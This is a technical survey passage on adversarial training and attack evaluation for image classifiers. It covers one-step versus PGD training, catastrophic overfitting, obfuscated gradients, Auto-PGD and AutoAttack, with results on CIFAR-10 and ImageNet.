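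The evidence on how the share of clean images affects robustness comes only from one-step training. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced all 32 images in the batch with adversarial ones, instead of 16, accuracy on adversarial images at ε = 16 rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.3%. We can only guess whether a larger share of adversarial images would have made their iterated training succeed.

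The number of steps made the difference on CIFAR-10, where FGSM training gave 0% accuracy under PGD and seven-step training gave 45.8%. But this cannot explain why iterated training failed on ImageNet. It is also unclear whether the random start was essential. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) cast doubt on the idea that it helps by training the network on images from all over the box. They moved each PGD training image to a corner of the box, so the network was never trained on images from the interior. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They did not test PGD training without the random start.

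The size of ε may be the most important difference. Later ImageNet networks kept useful accuracy under PGD at much smaller values of ε. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 43% top-1 accuracy at ε = 2/255 after 12 hours of training, and credits Ali Shafahi and colleagues with reaching the same level in 50 hours in 2019. That ε is an eighth of the largest one used in the 2016 training. These results show that some robustness is possible on ImageNet at small ε, but not that the 2016 approach would have worked with a smaller ε.

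### The return of one-step training

PGD training is slow because it runs a full attack before each update of the weights. With a seven-step attack, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation with "free" adversarial training, which uses the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on each batch and carries the perturbation over to the next batch.

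Wong and colleagues suspected that the method worked mainly because each attack started from a perturbation other than zero. If so, FGSM with a random start should do as well. They drew the start uniformly from the whole ε-box, took one sign step of size α, and clipped the result to the box. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, they found:

| Training attack | Clean | Under PGD | Training time |
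|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, α = 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The training runs in all five rows use techniques from a fast-training competition, such as low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Mądry and colleagues' original training took more than 80 hours.

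Wong and colleagues say the one-step method is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but PGD was still almost five points better under the same fast training. It is more surprising that one gradient per image can produce any lasting robustness to PGD, since earlier one-step training had produced none.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network in one-step training becomes fairly robust and then abruptly loses its robustness to iterated attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient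 at a random point of its box, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. FGSM requires the loss to be nearly linear across the box, and after this drop it no longer was. The resulting network has masked gradients, like the one Tramèr and colleagues examined.

#### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start prevents the collapse by varying the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it only raises the ε at which the collapse occurs. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6, and the random start with α = 1.25ε extended this to ε = 9. At ε = 10, accuracy under PGD was again zero.

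They propose that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. Suppose the gradient is positive, so the step goes up. A pixel that starts at a random offset η ends at η + α, or at ε if clipping stops it there. Averaging the square of the final offset over all starting points gives

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

For α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per pixel is 0.79ε², so a typical pixel moves by about 0.89ε, or 7.1 units when ε = 8. For α = 2ε, it is exactly ε², the same as with plain FGSM, and training with that step size failed. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations.

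If this account is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do as well as the random start, and it did. With early stopping, which ends training before a collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for the step of 7 and 45.6% for the random start, compared with 36.4% for FGSM with a step of 8.

However, shorter perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022 Pau de Jorge and colleagues introduced an FGSM variant that adds more noise than ε allows and uses no clipping, so its perturbations can be longer than those of plain FGSM. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, training with this variant gave an average accuracy of 47.8% under AutoAttack, while the clipped random start averaged 43.1% and varied much more from run to run.

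#### A single filter can cause the collapse

The failure can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise, and its weights kept growing. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, the cosine between gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

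They therefore added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the image and at a random point in its box. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse even at ε = 32. But the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and used up much of the time saved.

On ImageNet, they saw no collapse with plain FGSM at ε = 2 or 4. At ε = 6, training with the random start collapsed after three passes through the data, while training with plain FGSM did not. They had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

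### One-step and PGD training in 2026

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast training methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. They allowed no extra training images, so these are not the highest robust accuracies known. Some of their results under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
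| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 minutes |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LIET is a one-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds against the plain PGD row, but the one-step methods also use averaged weights, a running average of the network's weights during training. The fair comparison is with the last row, where LIET gives about the same robustness in less than half the time.

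The benchmark also understates the collapse. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If a run collapsed halfway, its score therefore comes from a version saved before the collapse, which is presumably why plain FGSM scores 37.3% instead of zero.

#### Weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a network on plain FGSM images and saved both its current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Each batch moves the average by 0.05% of its distance to the current weights, so the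 average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or five passes through the data.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that one-step training has a robust solution and a degenerate one. Pan found no barrier between the two in these runs, and the training loss did almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust solution.

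Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. This fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too, but works with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and adversarial images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of that method collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. The four runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method scored 27.2% and 20.5%, slightly higher than PGD training, and never needed a reset.

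Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The PGD baseline also lacks the penalties on the logits and might improve with them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. The method still depends on an iterated attack, because it uses PGD to detect the collapse.

Other recent work describes the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that networks almost completely lose the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger. Both accounts may well be compatible with weight drift, since they describe what the network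 computes rather than how its weights reached their values.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes "abnormal adversarial examples", whose loss falls under attack. A few of them already appear before the collapse. The paper proposes penalising them, but this does not always work. In Pan's Tiny-ImageNet results, one version of this penalty averaged 8.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

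Iterated attacks can also fail to reveal the collapse if they use too few steps. In Pan's plain FGSM run, accuracy against three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten steps fooled the same network on most images.

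## Tests of how close projected gradient descent comes to the worst case

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to the worst case. Later researchers tested this claim by attacking the Mądry group's networks and many others with more steps, more starting points and different loss functions.

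### Runs from 100,000 starting points

Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-box and ran it until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for any one image and network fell within a narrow range, without outliers.

The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is about 8 × √(2 × 3,072/3), or 362, when ε = 8. On a straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

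The loss on these images therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so an attacker does not need to find a particular one. If even one starting point in 10,000 had led to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs would almost certainly have reached it.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may still exist. All the runs used the same loss, gradients and step rule, so a fault in any of these would have affected every run. For example, if the gradient had rounded to zero everywhere, no run would have moved, and the final losses would still have been close together. Ten images are also a small sample.

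"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" focuses on attackers who use only gradients, and compares this to cryptography, where proofs usually cover only attackers with limited computing time. But an attacker who uses only gradients can still choose a different loss function or step rule, and later attacks did both.

### More steps and more restarts

Even on their own MNIST network, extra computation made a difference. With ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, the results were:

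| Steps | Random starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The error rate rose from 6.8% to 10.7%, so the attack that used the least computation missed more than a third of the errors found by the one that used the most. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and other settings did not lower it much further.

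These gains are compatible with tightly clustered losses, because a slightly higher loss can make the network misclassify an image that it had only just classified correctly.

### Defences that obscure their gradients

PGD can be much less reliable on other networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. Some used operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others randomly changed the image or the network, or used such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

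Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. With ten levels, it replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the code 1111110000, which has a one for every level that the value exceeds. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real code in the forward pass but the slope of a gradual version of it in the backward pass. (The straight-through estimator in the later printing experiments is a special case of this technique.)

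They attacked defences that use randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. With ε = 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8, accuracy changed as follows:

| Defence | In the original paper | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

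PixelDefend is meant to remove the perturbation by moving the image towards more probable ones before classifying it. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47% under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust.

Some overestimates of robustness came from tests that did not use PGD. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each one, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

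They also list signs that an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Unlimited perturbations do not cause errors on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The thermometer paper had reported the second sign, with images transferred from another network lowering accuracy to 67% while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. Something close to the last sign appeared in 2016, when the basic iterative method's success against Inception v3 levelled off as ε grew.

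### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed training a network to give similar logits to the clean and adversarial versions of an image. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted attack with ε = 16, compared with 1.5% for the training method of Mądry and colleagues.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in that team's code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps in a new implementation, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of the images. Kannan's team accepted the result but said that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so the published 27.9%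 accuracy and the 0.6% are for different networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared weak and strong attacks on the same networks. They included two cheaper methods from Kannan's paper: clean logit pairing, which compares the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Accuracy on 1,000 images was:

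| Network | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | The same, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, ε = 76.5** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| **Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16, targeted** | | | |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
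| PGD training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 units, and the stronger one took 200 steps of 50 units, with up to 10,000 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet, the default attack took 10 steps of 2 units, and the stronger one took 400 steps of 4 units, with up to 100 restarts.

The weak attack could even produce the wrong ranking of defences. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing appeared more robust than PGD training under the default attack but was much less robust under the strongest one. On MNIST, however, it was about as robust as PGD training.

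### When the starting point matters

A single run fooled the ordinary MNIST network on every image, so restarts could not improve the attack. Dong and colleagues also fooled an undefended Inception v3 on every image without a random start.

Using 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on the PGD-trained MNIST network, 25 points on the network trained with clean logit pairing, and 34 points on the one trained with logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss around images in the last two networks can have many local peaks that stop an attack early.

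They plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs for individual digits on the network with clean logit pairing. For some digits, the loss rose above 2.3 only from a good starting point. A network with ten classes must be wrong when its loss is above that level. If one start in 1,000 works, 20 restarts have only a 2% chance of finding one, while 10,000 restarts almost certainly will. The tight clusters of final losses that Mądry and colleagues observed are therefore not a general property of neural networks.

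These experiments compare one random start with many, but they don't compare a random start with starting at the original image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give some evidence on the second comparison in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. For each attack they tested on robust networks, they chose the start that gave the lowest accuracy, which was a random start for ordinary PGD and the original image for a version that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. A random start matters most when the gradient at the original image is misleading, as in the networks trained with one-step attacks that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

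### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Finding good settings for PGD by trial and error takes a lot of computation, and a researcher testing a new defence has little incentive to search hard. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a version of PGD in which the user sets only the number of steps. They had found that the loss soon levels off with a fixed step size, however long the attack runs.

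Their method, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum. With ε = 8, the step size can fall from 16 units to 1/16 of a unit. The attack explores the box with large early steps, and the small later steps let it settle near a peak, which the constant steps in the two-pixel example did not allow.

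### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy can also make an attack fail, because multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its labels but can stop the attack completely. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the second class has a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces this to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then also rounds to zero, so a sign step leaves the image unchanged.

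Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss remains −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves it unchanged. The loss is positive only if the predicted label is wrong.

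In tests on 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. The best fixed-step version of PGD, which also used momentum, reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% and 48.5% with the same two losses. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy by a further 4.3 to 5.5 points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

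### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks to form AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR runs for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also tries nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

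An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every network, so nobody has to tune them.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original paper, which had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

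The results for two networks by Mądry and colleagues and a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang illustrate the range:

| | Mądry, MNIST | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously reported | 89.6% | 47.0% | 66.9% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.6% | 44.8% | 69.6% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.6% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Square Attack | 88.6% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% | 26.9% |

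The earlier figures for the PGD-trained networks were only one to three points too high, which largely supports Mądry and colleagues' claims about their own networks. The figure for Wang and Zhang's defence was 40 points too high. A better step rule alone did not reveal the error, since accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was still 69.6%.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than Auto-PGD on MNIST. This is a sign of masked gradients by the criteria of Athalye and colleagues. One possible cause is the thresholding in the network's first layer, which leaves some pixels with no useful gradient.

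#### A network with a proven lower bound

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network so that a computer could often prove that no change within ε = 0.3 makes the network misclassify a given image. The proofs cover 93.32% of the test images. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures.

The original paper reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which was 2.4 to 3.1 points too high. Auto-PGD with DLR lowered the figure to 94.88%, still 0.9 to 1.6 points too high. Good gradient attacks can therefore come close to the worst case, but this network may be unusually easy to assess because it was trained to make the proofs possible. Mosbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that such proof methods did not yet scale to ImageNet.

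### Is the sign necessary?

AutoAttack still uses sign steps under the max norm, which discard the size of each gradient entry. Yang and colleagues asked whether this weakens an attack. They compared ordinary PGD with a version that adds the raw gradient and with their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD).

RGD keeps a hidden perturbation u that may leave the box, and clips only the copy that it shows to the network:

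uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + η∇J(X + clip(uₜ), y).

Suppose ε = 8 and strong gradients have pushed a pixel's hidden change to 12. The change in the network's input is limited to 8. If the next step is −3, the hidden change falls to 9, and the input change stays at 8. Ordinary clipping would have discarded the extra 4 units, so the same step would have reduced the input change to 5.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, they found:

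| Attack | Accuracy after 1 step | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.5% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

Sign steps did worst at first but later overtook raw gradient steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger movements of sign steps, which take more pixels to the edge of the box. They support this with a theorem that, in a network with one hidden layer, the rise in loss at each step is at most proportional to the size of the movement. The theorem shows that small movements limit the rise in loss, but it does not show that large movements produce a large rise.

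RGD matched or beat sign steps in all 19 combinations of network and ε, but never by more than 1.2 points. Sign steps beat the simple raw-gradient attack in 15 of the 19. The differences might be smaller in longer runs, since all of these attacks took only seven steps. The researchers tuned the step size for each attack. For raw gradients, they searched from 1 to at least 30,000, which suggests that sign steps are much easier to set up.

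In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) also let the perturbation leave the box during the attack, but added a growing penalty to bring it back. Their main gain again came from the loss. In targeted attacks, a common loss lowers only the highest-scoring wrong class other than the target. Two such classes can then alternate as the highest-scoring, so the target never scores highest. Lin and colleagues instead lowered every logit above the target's at once. With this loss, Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial images, depending on the network and dataset. Replacing clipping with the penalty added only another 0.3% to 1.3% and required tuning for each defence.

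### Decaying steps and convergence

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, give a mathematical account of why sign steps may fail to settle. For a pixel with gradient gᵢ, the sign step can be written as

α sign(gᵢ) = (α/|gᵢ|) gᵢ.

A signed gradient step is an ordinary gradient step whose step size in coordinate i is α/|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient in that coordinate. Near a smooth peak, gᵢ approaches zero, so this step size grows when it should shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* makes the same point and adds that dividing by an average of past gradients instead would turn PGD into AdaGrad, a standard training algorithm.

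Tao and colleagues apply their remedy to the momentum attack MI-FGSM. They replace the sign with a multiplier for each pixel that can fall but never rise:

dₜ,ᵢ = min(1/|mₜ₊₁,ᵢ|, dₜ₋₁,ᵢ),

where m is the running sum of gradients. Each pixel then moves by αₜdₜ,ᵢmₜ₊₁,ᵢ before clipping. They prove that if the loss is concave in the box, the step size αₜ shrinks as 1/√t and the momentum fades, then the loss at the average of the images visited comes within a constant times 1/√T of the maximum after T steps. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

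The concavity assumption is doubtful. Tao and colleagues justify it by noting that the box is small and that a successful attack raises the loss, but a loss can rise without being concave. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between separate maxima, which cannot happen with a concave function. The experiments also used a constant αₜ instead of one that shrinks. In addition, the attack returns its last image, while the theorem concerns the average.

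The experiments measured how well attacks transferred to other networks. With ResNet-50 as the source, Inception v3 as the target and ε = 16/255, the success rate of the basic iterative method fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. The step size was ε/T, where T is the number of steps, as in the tests by Dong and colleagues. With ten steps, the new multiplier raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 12.5% to 13.4% on a vision transformer.

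Part of this gain may come from larger steps, because Tao and colleagues set αₜ to between two and four times the usual ε/T. On the source network, the attack succeeded on every image with or without the new multiplier, so the results do not show whether decaying steps bring a white-box attack closer to the worst case.

### Current tests and scores

PGD is still common in evaluations. Hou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers typically run it for 20, 50 or 100 steps. AutoAttack, however, has become the usual standard for comparing defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it widely accepted and takes its networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The study includes 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255 and 30 ImageNet networks tested at 4/255.

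According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a very large network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In 2024, Bartoldson's team reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network at the same ε. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% in 2020 for the one network they tested. In 2023, Chang Liu and colleagues reported just under 60% for a large transformer, one of the highest published figures.

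Scores are not always comparable, even when papers name the same attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which its authors consider too weak to matter for their networks, and tests only a quarter of the images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. Leaving out FAB could matter more for unusual defences. On the network by Wang and Zhang, FAB was the strongest of the four attacks, reducing the network's accuracy to 29.1%.

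Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its settings are fixed, so it cannot adapt to how a new defence works. Athalye and colleagues ask researchers to also try an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.
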